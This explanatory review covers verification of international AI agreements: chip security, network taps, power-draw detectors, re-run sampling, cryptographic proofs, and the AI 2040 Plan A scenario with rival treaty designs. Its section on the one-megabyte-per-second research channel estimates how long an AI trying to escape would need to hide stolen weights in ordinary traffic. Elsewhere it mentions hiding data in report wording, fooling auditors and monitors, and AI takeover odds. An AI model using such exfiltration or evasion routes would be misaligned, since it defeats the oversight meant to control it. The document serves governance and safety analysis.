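1. Security features inside AI chips could ensure that a chip runs only approved software and keeps a record of its work for confidential analysis. Some versions are already common because they protect against hackers. This layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, but a verifier would have to trust chips made by someone else, and insecure chips might need replacing.
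2. Network taps copy the data that passes between chips, so that the verifier can look for anything that does not fit the declared work. Both sides would examine the taps first. Owners could add some versions to existing data centres, though the strongest need new hardware around the chips.
3. Analogue sensors measure physical signs of activity, such as power use. Trusted computers re-run samples of the declared work, and the verifier checks whether all the declared work adds up to the total that the sensors suggest.
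4. Whistleblower programmes let staff report violations privately to a designated body. They need no new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.
5. In interviews, inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies. Better lie detection might help, but governments could also abuse it.
6. National intelligence agencies can use spies, hacking and intercepted messages without the prover's permission. Other countries would find it hard to check what the agencies claimed to have found.

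A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance, and the others would cover its mistakes, but some layers could fail together. Network taps and analogue sensors both rely on a small cluster of trusted computers to analyse the evidence, so a fault there could defeat both. The three layers that depend on people could all fail if a state gave the secret work to a few loyal staff.

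Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every engineering problem they identified. But their evidence came from earlier publications and 18 interviews with experts, and they expect a cheat could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. They also warn that verification could itself leak secrets or concentrate power. As one safeguard, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any penalty.

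### What Oxford researchers think is verifiable

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates which kinds of agreements that states might make could already be verified, and which could be verified after five years of serious work.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
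| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | Yes, with the same condition |
| Pool resources in a joint project | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in AI computing | No | Maybe |
| Regulate the work done in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very little | To a limited extent |

Their main finding is that many agreements need no speculative technology. States would regulate data centres by installing simple, purpose-built monitoring hardware in them. They would also build a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, where computers could analyse confidential evidence without revealing it. Agreements on weapons are much harder to verify, because weapons move around and armies will not let a rival inspect them.

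Harack and colleagues deliberately made four pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a future treaty may have to cover even that work. A scheme that works under all four should also work in easier conditions.

Even so, the "yes" for data centres is a forecast about equipment that nobody had built. It is also not fully independent of the report on the six layers, because Miles Brundage helped write both reports. This report's lead author later argued in *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

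### Fingerprints, samples and re-runs

Most of these proposals rely on the same basic procedure, which *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes in detail. Naci Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international agreement to restrict AI training.

The procedure depends on a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash or create a different file with the same hash.

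1. Taps on the network cables record the work as it happens.
2. The taps calculate a hash of each record and send only the hashes to the verifier. The prover keeps the records themselves.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks for the records behind them.
4. The prover takes those records to a sealed facility with no outside connection. Computers there confirm that the records match their hashes, then repeat the calculations to see whether they give the recorded results.
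5. The facility releases only an answer in a form agreed beforehand, such as "match" or "no match".

The prover has to commit to every record before learning which ones the verifier will choose. Altering a record afterwards would change its hash.

Sampling reduces the number of records a verifier has to check. If a fraction *p* of the records are false and the verifier checks *k* records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With 1% of records false and 300 checked, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The chance is almost the same whether there are a million records or a billion.

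Rare violations are harder to catch. If only one record in 10,000 is false, 300 checks have a 3% chance of finding a false record, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 checks. A large secret training run would probably affect many records, but a single forbidden question to a model might affect only one. The formula also works only if a false record always fails the test, and it covers only work that the taps recorded.

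Cankaya argues that a verification system does not have to be perfect, because a state that joins an agreement wants to avoid getting caught. A state that cheats in secret is exposed the first time it fails, whereas an open attacker can try again. Cheating is not worthwhile when the likely penalty, multiplied by the chance of detection, is greater than the expected gain.

False alarms weaken this deterrent. A failed match could result from cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that changed one digit in a chip's memory. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it screened five million and one honest check in a million failed, the verifier would have five unexplained failures every day. A cheat could pass off a real violation as another error, while a suspicious government could treat every bug as a breach. Cankaya therefore wants both sides to measure typical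 errors first, and to agree on how to investigate a failure until they can identify its cause.

### Getting the same answer twice

Re-running a calculation is a useful check only if an honest repeat gives the same answer. AI chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a chip adds two tiny numbers to a huge one separately, rounding may erase both, but if it adds the tiny numbers together first, their sum may be large enough to affect the result. Thousands of such small differences can lead to slightly different outputs. Accepting approximate matches allows for these differences but leaves some room for undetected cheating.

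The problem looks solvable for inference, the use of a finished model. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports that, with modern software, a verifier can reproduce results exactly if it knows the hardware, software versions, weights and how the chips divide the work. It must also know how many requests the chips were processing together, which changes from moment to moment. An earlier method made the results independent of that number but slowed the chips by about 20%. Recording the number avoids the slowdown. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers, the verifier does not even need identical hardware.

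Training is harder to repeat exactly, especially on different chips. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) allowed for this by measuring how much honest repeats differ and rejecting anything outside that range. Their system keeps records at intervals during training and repeats a random selection of the stretches between them. It caught every example of four common kinds of departure from the declared training, such as skipped work. They also tested a fifth kind, in which the trainer knew the limits and stayed within them, but this never changed the model's behaviour as intended. With the limits set for a particular task, the system wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest stretches.

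The checks increased computation by 14.3%. Cankaya thinks verification equipment should add less than 10% to the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Computation and hardware cost are different measures, but the comparison suggests that checking training may be too expensive for now.

Su and colleagues designed OVIG for a customer who pays another company to adapt a model. It assumes that most of the auditors are honest and that the company cares about losing a deposit. It does not keep the data private during a dispute, so states could not use it in its present form to check a rival's secret training run.

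### Fingerprinting everything that enters or leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for the first two steps of the procedure. It would sit on every cable between a data centre's chips and the outside world and hash everything that passed through. It would also even out the timing of messages and rewrite their technical labels, since either could carry hidden information.

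Neither side trusts the other's chips. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of hardware checks which concluded that no single technique can assure a buyer that a capable adversary has not tampered with a chip. They propose that each side rely on its own chips. The hashes travel to the verifier as light through a glass fibre, and a simple splitter gives the prover a copy. The prover can confirm that the verifier receives only correct hashes, but cannot change them. When the device needs a random number, both sides contribute to it, so neither can choose it.

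The paper gives a detailed design but includes no test of a working device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus fairly cheap parts.

The device would make it very difficult to send the results of secret work out of a data centre through the cables, but it would not directly prevent the work itself. Guards would have to stop anyone from taking the results out another way. Cankaya and colleagues designed the device for data centres that answer customers' requests, where traffic is fairly predictable. The prover would have to store every recorded message for as long as the agreement required, which would create another collection of secrets to protect.

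### Reading a chip's electrical current

Electrical sensors have produced some of the most encouraging results so far. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) describes an experiment with one advanced Nvidia chip. A coil clamped around the chip's power cable recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip sat idle, answered requests or trained a model.

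Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of AI training. They were right 97–98% of the time, but one detected only 43% of training when the operator disguised it in a way that was new to the detector. Kimpson gave a detection program examples of permitted work only, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar, including disguises nobody had predicted.

The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. In recordings from a separate day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

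The false alarm rate is the first obstacle to using this in a real data centre. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 an hour. That rate is based on a single alarm, which is too little data for a reliable estimate. A verifier could combine readings from many chips, but the rate would have to fall enormously.

The test model was also tiny, with 168 million weights, and nobody adjusted the disguises to fool this detector. The method depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves something out, the detector usually raises constant alarms, which shows that something is wrong. But if the operator corrupts the recording, the detector can miss hidden training without warning, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording closely.

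In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked a different question, how much hidden work a power meter could rule out if the operator did everything possible to mislead it, and their result was much less hopeful. The energy needed for a calculation varies, so the same reading can fit very different amounts of work. In the worst case, the meter could not exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the measured chip's declared capacity (the figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others). One deliberate attempt hid at least 41%.

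Adding the strictest extra checks, including re-running the declared work, lowered the limit to 5.9%. If that figure held for a site with 100,000 chips, the equivalent of 5,900 chips could still do secret work. Baker and colleagues want verifiers to be able to detect work on that scale if it lasts several months.

The two studies are compatible. Kimpson looked for the pattern that training leaves in the current and tested this method against disguises prepared in advance. Kimpson, Baker and Graham used only the total energy and assumed a much more capable cheat. Mauricio Baker also led the work on the six layers, one of which relies on power sensors, so this result is a useful correction from within the field. Sensors can support other checks but are too weak to replace them.

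### Proofs and sealed auditors

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, it could replace the sealed facility. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes three types for AI. The first proves that an answer came from a particular model that the prover has committed to but not revealed. The second proves that every step of training used the declared data and weights. The third proves only some property of the training, for example that the finished model reaches a claimed score on questions the auditor chooses. For a long training run, the third type takes much less computation than the second because the amount does not depend on the number of steps.

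These proofs still require a great deal of extra computing. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The prover commits to a record of the model's internal calculations, then opens a few entries for checking. The auditor sees those entries, so the method gives up some secrecy for speed. It also covers only inference and assumes that the developer trained the model correctly.

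Some questions, such as whether code includes an adequate safeguard, cannot be expressed as a mathematical proof. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes that an AI auditor running in a protected part of a chip read the code and send the verifier signed answers to its questions, but never the code itself. For harder questions, the auditor could consult a more capable model elsewhere, though the company running that model would see some of the confidential material. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that AI systems could do this kind of confidential work within one to four years. It added that they must become harder to manipulate, since the party being checked could try to trick the auditor.

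Companies have already tried hiding an evaluator's information from a developer. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot by Google DeepMind and AVERI, an auditing institute that Brundage runs, in which Google could not see the evaluator's test questions. This stops a developer from preparing for the test and keeps dangerous questions, such as those about hacking, away from its staff. The method could soon be used more widely, because Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to commission independent audits from January 2028. But Google took part voluntarily, and a rival state might not agree to such a test.

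Daley worries that compliance reports, even when correct, can reveal more than intended once a verifier has collected enough of them. Daley mentions research that measured what the verifier learned beyond the intended answer in six small, well-defined verification tasks, and found ways to reduce this extra information. Daley considers the method useful but does not think it proves that a whole inspection system could protect its secrets from a hostile state.

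### What exists and what needs research

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms as deployable now, near-term (needing engineering but no new science), needing research, or speculative. The table combines some of those ratings with other researchers' estimates.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable now | Ansari |
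| Measuring a data centre's total power use | Deployable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI work | Ansari |
| Recognising training from a chip's activity | Deployable now if the operator cooperates, near-term if it does not | Ansari |
| Checking the identity of customers who rent many chips | Near-term | Ansari |
| Whistleblower programmes | Ready to implement | Baker and colleagues |
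| AI auditors that read secrets and report only results | 1–4 years from 2025 | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| Complete system for regulating data centres | Within five years, with serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Counters inside chips that measure compute | 1.5–4 years of development, then 4 years to become widespread | Ansari |

The tools that exist mostly help a government oversee companies on its own territory. The tools a treaty would need most, including compute counters and cryptographic proofs of training, are the least developed. Existing chips count their operations, but the counters are designed for finding faults, and the chip owner's software can access them. A dedicated guard processor in a sealed case would be more secure, though nobody has published a measurement of how much it would slow the chip.

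If chip companies had begun work when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, compute counters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Harack and colleagues are more optimistic because their scheme adds equipment to existing data centres instead of waiting for new chips. Ansari also warns that rules on compute counters are practical while only a few companies can make advanced chips, and that this may change before the research is finished.

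### Finding data centres that nobody declared

Verifiers can use monitoring equipment only at sites they know about. The experiments on traffic, current and re-running all concern such sites, so finding hidden ones still depends mainly on older methods. Satellites can photograph construction and detect heat, and electricity records can reveal an unusually large customer. These methods cannot easily distinguish an AI data centre from one that runs climate simulations. Ansari found no published measurement of how often power-based detection of training gives a false alarm.

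Small sites are harder to find than large ones. In a simulation summarised by MIRI, Robi Rahman found that training spread across many small clusters could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold. The cost would be unappealing but not prohibitive for a determined developer. Rahman recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting unregistered hardware. Chip tracking seems especially important, because a verifier who knows how many advanced chips a country has received can ask where any missing ones are.

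### Laboratory tests and hostile states

In laboratory tests, researchers choose both the detector and the tricks used against it. A hostile state could buy similar equipment, study it in private for years, and act only once it had found a weakness. Published detection rates can't give the chance of catching such a state, because they apply only to the tricks the researchers tried. They also come from small trials, whereas a treaty system would have to work on huge numbers of chips for years while the owner of the building looked for faults.

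Hardware security is another unknown. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its report on verification mechanisms warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Ansari suggests aiming for equipment that clearly shows tampering rather than equipment that is tamper-proof. International nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. This standard requires people to examine the equipment regularly, so the technology would reduce but not eliminate the need for human access.

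Adversarial trials would give better evidence. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot projects and having companies, intelligence agencies and contest entrants try to defeat the equipment. Two governments could also test it together on a data centre that held no valuable secrets. This would measure error rates under realistic conditions, but the governments would still have to make a political decision about which rates were acceptable.

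### Why compute is an imperfect stand-in for capability

Even perfect monitoring of compute would not reveal how dangerous a model was. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years a developer could reach that level with an eighth of the original compute, well below a threshold that once covered models of that ability. A fixed threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models may also soon cover many ordinary ones, because, according to Ansari, training compute for frontier models has doubled about every six months.

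Baker and colleagues make the related point that proving a model used less than a certain amount of compute does not show that the limit makes anyone safer. Verifiers could instead test what models can do, but MIRI notes that AI is improving faster than evaluators' ability to test it. Verifiers would also need to know that the model they tested was the one the developer used.

The remaining option is to check algorithms and data as well as compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers nearly 30 ways to do this, including reviews of training code and international search warrants. Whistleblower protection is the easiest, since it needs no technical research. Reviewing code would reveal the algorithmic secrets that the rest of the system is designed to hide, so Scher suggests that automated reviewers read it and call in a person only when something looks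 wrong. Both governments would have to trust these reviewers with their most valuable research.

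## The Plan A scenario and its four degrees of research transparency

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes year by year how the United States and China could delay superintelligence, or AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field, until 2040. The non-profit research group, which Kokotajlo directs, recommends publishing almost all of the two countries' algorithmic secrets. Engineers who design verification equipment usually try to keep each country's secrets hidden from the other. The plan also goes further than Kokotajlo's 2025 essay, which asked mainly for openness about capabilities and safety cases. Axios' *First look* (2026) notes that Vice President JD Vance read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*.

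### A recommendation in the form of a story

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises the plot. Companies are on course to automate AI research in 2030 and build superintelligence soon afterwards. In 2029 the US president proposes a joint slowdown, and China accepts. Both countries declare their large purchases of AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training. Research restarts in 2030 under four principles: buy time for safety work, make research public, let many companies and countries catch up, and keep progress reversible. Developers pause again in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and cautiously resume in 2040.

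The Plan A scenario recommends a policy and predicts its consequences. Its authors chose this form because they think many policy proposals turn out not to work when someone tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed. This exercise, which they call "scenario scrutiny", can expose a missing step or a rule that defeats its own purpose. For example, the world would keep building chips during a slowdown, so if the agreement failed, the race would restart faster than before. They therefore want each country to be able to destroy the other's new data centres.

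A story cannot show that a plan is likely to work, even though detail tends to make the story more believable. If a plan needs ten separate steps and each has a 90% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds only about 35% of the time. Plan A also assumes that some of its hardest steps succeed. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of it, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the story, while other countries behave as they naturally would. As Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a story that assumes a political transformation cannot test a policy that depends on it.

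### Four options for research data centres

Any arrangement in the Plan A scenario must meet three requirements. Each government must be able to check the other without trusting it, the weights must be safe from a hostile state, and the public must still be able to use advanced models. The reason for the last requirement is that people learn more from using a model than from reading its test results. Four options meet all three requirements.

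| Option | What leaves the research data centre | Who sees the research | Estimated share of algorithmic secrets leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly all code, methods and results. Weights go only to data centres that serve customers | Everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Reports that both governments approve, weights for customer data centres, and researchers going home | Researchers and US and Chinese auditors. The public reads redacted reports | 47% |
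| Algorithmic security | Weights for customer data centres | Researchers and auditors who live on site and cannot send messages out | 14% |
| Ban on large-scale research | Nothing, because there is no such research | Inspectors see chips and declarations, but no algorithms | No estimate |

Filtered transparency covers a wide range. With few redactions it is close to total transparency, and with many it is close to algorithmic security.

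Algorithmic security requires the strictest conditions because a researcher can memorise a training method, and someone could hide secret data in the wording of a harmless-looking report. Nobody on site could therefore go home or write to the outside world. The governments would learn too little to supervise their auditors inside, so they would have to trust the auditors to make the decisions.

A ban would mean replacing Plan A with another proposal, Plan S, although the Plan A scenario does include a ban of about six months in 2029. One author wrote in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The team prefers Plan A because it expects any ban to break down eventually. Safety researchers would have learned less in the meantime because they would have had no new models to study.

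### How much would leak

The authors say they are not security experts, call the three percentages very rough guesses, and invite security experts to make better forecasts. The figure for total transparency is below 100% partly because companies would keep large datasets private and some techniques are hard to copy without the same hardware or a similar amount of compute.

If the guesses are roughly right, filtered transparency would give up public scrutiny and still leak almost half the secrets. Publishing everything would raise that share by only 20 percentage points. This is a good argument for total transparency over filtered transparency, but not over algorithmic security.

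RAND agrees that training methods are harder to protect than weights but considers the problem "not intractable". It estimates that each year's algorithmic improvements have the same effect as tripling the available compute. If progress continued at this rate and a covert project obtained the share of it estimated for each degree of transparency, total transparency would multiply the project's effective compute by about 40 after five years (3 to the power of 5 × 0.67). Filtered transparency would multiply it by 13, and algorithmic security by 2.

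Plan A is meant to avoid gains on this scale by slowing the invention of new algorithms, so that most improvement comes from larger training runs. Its percentages also don't show when a method leaks, and a method that leaks after three years is much less useful to a covert project than one it can read the same day.

### Separate sites and three databases

Under total research transparency, Plan A's preferred design, companies do research and serve customers in separate data centres. A customer site accepts any request but releases only the model's verified answers. Most conversations with customers stay private. Models that help with AI research run at the research sites, under the strictest controls.

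Several companies share each research campus but still own their equipment. American and Chinese auditors use monitoring devices, many of which still need development, to make sure that every company records its work. The records go into three databases:

- **The closed database** holds the weights, the models' internal calculations, and some of the training data and settings. No person can look inside it, including the company's own researchers.
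- **The internal database** holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' chains of thought. Only people physically on site can read it directly.
- **The public database** records everything that enters or leaves the site, including what the companies' researchers do there and what outsiders ask to see.

An outsider could ask an AI to search the internal database and write a report on, say, a new training method. The report would then appear in the public database. Outsiders could also buy computing time at the site, watch a training run and experiment on a partly trained model, with the same access as the company's staff.

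The boundary of the closed database is a weak point, because a company could hide a valuable method by classifying it as a protected setting or building it into private training data. The public could not detect this, so the task would fall to the auditors.

### One megabyte per second

To protect the model weights, the research site can send out only about one megabyte per second. A megabyte holds roughly the text of a long novel, so code and written explanations would get out almost immediately. But a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At about 86 gigabytes a day, sending it would take some 23 days and use the channel's entire capacity.

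A thief, or an AI trying to escape, would therefore have to hide the weights in ordinary traffic. Stealing them through 1% of the channel would take more than six years. Astral Codex Ten estimates decades, which is right for this model only if the thief gets less than about 0.3% of the channel. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the time to a quarter. People would bid for space on the channel in a continuous auction. Anyone could search the public copies for hidden data, though a well-hidden message might look like normal text.

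The limit does not protect the route to the customer sites. New models have to travel there over a much faster connection for customers to use them, so a thief would have good reason to attack that connection instead.

### Bad regulation or covert projects

Plan A recommends total transparency because it considers bad regulation a greater danger than covert projects. Regulators would have to decide, for example, whether to allow a new design that learns from less data but is also easier to understand. If the research were secret, the only experts with current knowledge would work for the companies under regulation. Letting rival companies inspect each other would help, since each would gladly report a competitor's recklessness, but all of them would still want weak rules for the industry. Publishing the research would let experts outside the industry check the evidence too.

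The METR researcher who found the company questionnaires too restrictive supports this argument in *Total research transparency would be nice*, on Planned Obsolescence. A friend of the researcher compared the process to checking a building's security without its plans by asking, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?"

Publication would also make cheating harder. A company might learn to fool a few overworked auditors, but it could not predict every analysis outsiders would run on its records. It would be equally hard to train a model to secretly serve its makers, because each training step would leave a record.

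The drawback is that a covert project could read everyone else's research and publish none of its own. This could help it considerably, since findings by Mertens and colleagues suggest that methods matter most for smaller models. Alexander reports that the team expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Hamamoto notes that the scenario puts the hidden share at no more than about 1%. However, *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

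### Would companies stop racing?

Plan A also claims that sharing algorithms would remove much of the motive to race. Its example is research into models that reason in a form people cannot read. Many researchers think this would make AI more dangerous, but each company has a reason to try it in case a rival does. Under total transparency, companies could see that nobody was trying it, and anyone who did would have to share the benefit. If only government auditors could see the research, a company could keep the advantage and would have a reason to persuade the auditors that the method was safe.

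A reader of *AI 2040: Plan A* replied on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, that this underestimates the advantage of being first. Bostrom expects that advantage to be one of the incentives that survive openness. Companies could also compete on compute. Because the plan limits compute and the pace of research directly, it relies on transparency only as a second defence against racing.

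Publishing research may weaken the motive to invent while giving many more people the means to do so, and nobody has measured which effect is stronger. There is some historical evidence that openness doesn't prevent invention. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement pointed out that researchers gave away most of the important advances in AI, including the transformer.

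### The case for restricting publication

The same participant wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, as the United States has restricted knowledge of military radar since the Second World War. Researchers would need security clearances, and passing on advanced methods would be a serious crime. American and Chinese officials would work permanently in each other's laboratories. The participant feared that someone would publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centres useless.

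One of the plan's authors was open to stronger restrictions given enough political support, but thought limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. Another participant argued that if only the two governments knew about such an efficient method, each could run it secretly, and the agreement would depend on trust again. The supporter of restrictions accepted that this situation would probably still end in human extinction, and valued secrecy mainly because it would delay the discovery.

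The disagreement depends largely on how likely such a method is. Another participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress works only with large amounts of compute. If so, controls on data centres would remain useful. But a small yearly chance of finding an exception may become substantial over a decade. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* goes further, doubting that millions of expert-level AIs could work for years without producing superintelligence.

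### Publication cannot be undone

Another objection on the AI Alignment Forum is that a newly published technique could make an old open-weight model dangerously capable. People already have copies of such models, so nobody could take back either the model or the technique. Total transparency therefore fits badly with the plan's principle of reversibility, because governments cannot undo the publication of an algorithm the way they can switch off a data centre.

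Plan A calls for spotting dangerous research early and banning it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) quotes the scenario's example, in which a Chinese company publishes early results in 2031 on a model that can keep learning while people use it. Safety tests before release would no longer be reliable, because the model could gain new abilities afterwards. American regulators want a ban, but Chinese regulators disagree. The US president and Xi Jinping argue by phone and eventually agree to ban the work.

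By then any covert project has read the early results, which the authors say would be a "huge gift" to it. The critical essay mainly objects that the two leaders have no agreed way to settle their dispute. They can only bargain and threaten, and each can destroy much of the other's computing industry. One of the authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better procedure, and still considered the arrangement safer than an uncontrolled race.

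### Safety theatre, lost property and surveillance

Plan A acknowledges that total transparency could encourage "safety theatre", in which companies avoid tests that might embarrass them and do research that only looks responsible. Outsiders could partly make up for this by buying computing time and running the tests themselves, but they would need enough money and expertise, and would have to know what to test for.

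Companies would also lose very valuable intellectual property. Planned Obsolescence, which favours the idea, says the government would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give it up. The United States would also have to sacrifice much of its lead over China. Plan A agrees that leading companies and much of the US government would probably oppose total transparency, but still considers it the best policy.

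Privacy is a separate concern, because governments would have access to the data centres that serve the public. According to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan's guarantee that nobody will store conversations covers computing power equal to only 100,000 H100s, an advanced Nvidia chip. The plan allows the equivalent of up to 100 billion for uses without that guarantee, so about a millionth of the total is protected. An author replied that the plan would still work with a much larger private share, and that surveillance would be worse if fewer companies controlled AI. But the author conceded that the two governments could adopt the plan and later drop the privacy rules.

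### Friedman's objection

Dave Friedman argues that the United States and China could both fear uncontrolled AI and still be unable to agree on who keeps the lead, who sees the research and who sets the limits. This problem would remain even if all the monitoring equipment worked, because monitoring can reveal whether a country is keeping an agreement but can't make the terms acceptable. Plan A attracts China by giving it American algorithms and time to catch up, which are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If a deal preserved the American lead, China would see it as a way to hold the country back.

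Alexander answers that China is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. This explains only China's side. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also doubts that Chinese leaders think they are losing, since China is ahead in batteries, robots, electricity and many other industries. One of the authors replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. But a tie that becomes more attractive to one country normally becomes less attractive to the other.

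Kokotajlo gives a stronger reply in an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He argues that the country leading an AI race is also in danger, unlike a country with more nuclear weapons. Its own AI systems might turn on it, or its president might use them to become a dictator. If leaders in both countries believed this, each might prefer a tie to winning. Friedman calls this an "awakening" theory of politics. He thinks Chinese leaders could fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control.

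Even Coe and Vaynman's hopeful case, in which inspections reveal only compliance, assumes that two states can divide what they save by avoiding conflict. Friedman doubts that governments could divide the gains from an AI agreement, or that they would still accept the division after the balance of power changed. Total transparency makes such an agreement harder because it transfers much of the American lead at the start.

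Friedman also thinks the plan requires each country to have the other's strengths. The US government would have to direct private industry as quickly as China's can, despite Congress, the courts and companies' property rights. China would have to become as open to independent auditors as the United States. He objects to building new Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each rival could destroy the other's if the agreement failed, because in a crisis a government might attack first for fear of losing its own. He would start with narrow duties, limited inspections and concessions that either side could withdraw.

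### The authors' own odds

The authors do not expect governments to adopt Plan A. Hamamoto reports that five of them put the chance at between 3% and 15%, and Friedman gives the same range. The published summary of Kokotajlo's interview gives 5–20%, but that range includes plans similar to Plan A. The authors consider an almost unrestricted race the most likely outcome, at 25–50%.

Friedman also reports that the team estimates about a 48% chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with the 3–15% range, this implies a 2–8% chance that governments will adopt the plan and keep it working for a decade.

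Plan A can be unlikely and still be worth recommending if it is better than the alternatives. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimates a 72% chance of avoiding a hostile AI takeover under Plan A and 25% in a race. But the chance of collapse matters a great deal when choosing between the four degrees of transparency. If the agreement failed after five years of total transparency, the two governments could destroy the new data centres, but dozens of companies would still know how to build the most advanced models.

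Since publishing the scenario, Kokotajlo has moved closer to the gradual approach that Friedman prefers. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules. He expects this to slow Chinese developers too, since much of their progress builds on American work.

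## Other international designs, and what simulation games found

Under Plan A, the United States would give China most of its research in return for a slower race. Other designs would require less openness or include a different deal for the leading state.

| Design | What it limits | Who inspects | What stays secret | Why a leading state might join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty to halt development | Large training runs, and research that makes AI more capable | US and Chinese inspectors, and a joint technical body | Data stay on site, but inspectors see training code and data | Fear that superintelligence would kill everyone |
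| International agency and chip agreement | Frontier training in countries without adequate rules | National regulators, with the agency checking them | Usage reports can hide what the chips are computing | It keeps its lead and learns what others are doing |
| Allied joint project | Frontier training outside the project | The governments taking part | Research stays inside guarded sites | Tighter security under American leadership |
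| Deterrence by sabotage | Any bid for AI dominance | Rival states' spies | Whatever a state can hide | It cannot stop its rivals from making threats |
| Gradual preparation | Nothing yet | US officials inside companies, and intelligence agencies abroad | New breakthroughs | It gives up little and gains time |

### A draft treaty to halt development

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They want to stop anyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which might take decades.

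The rules for a new training run depend on how much compute it uses:

- Below 10²² operations, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a country must declare the run beforehand and show inspectors the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.

The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

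Within 120 days, each country would have to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to a declared site or have it monitored in place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not easily complete an illegal training run. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

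Better algorithms would soon undermine these limits. If the compute needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, work that takes 16 chips today would need less than one chip after three years. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training, training spread across many sites, new kinds of AI and better AI chips. It also bans publishing or teaching forbidden methods, whereas Plan A would publish almost everything.

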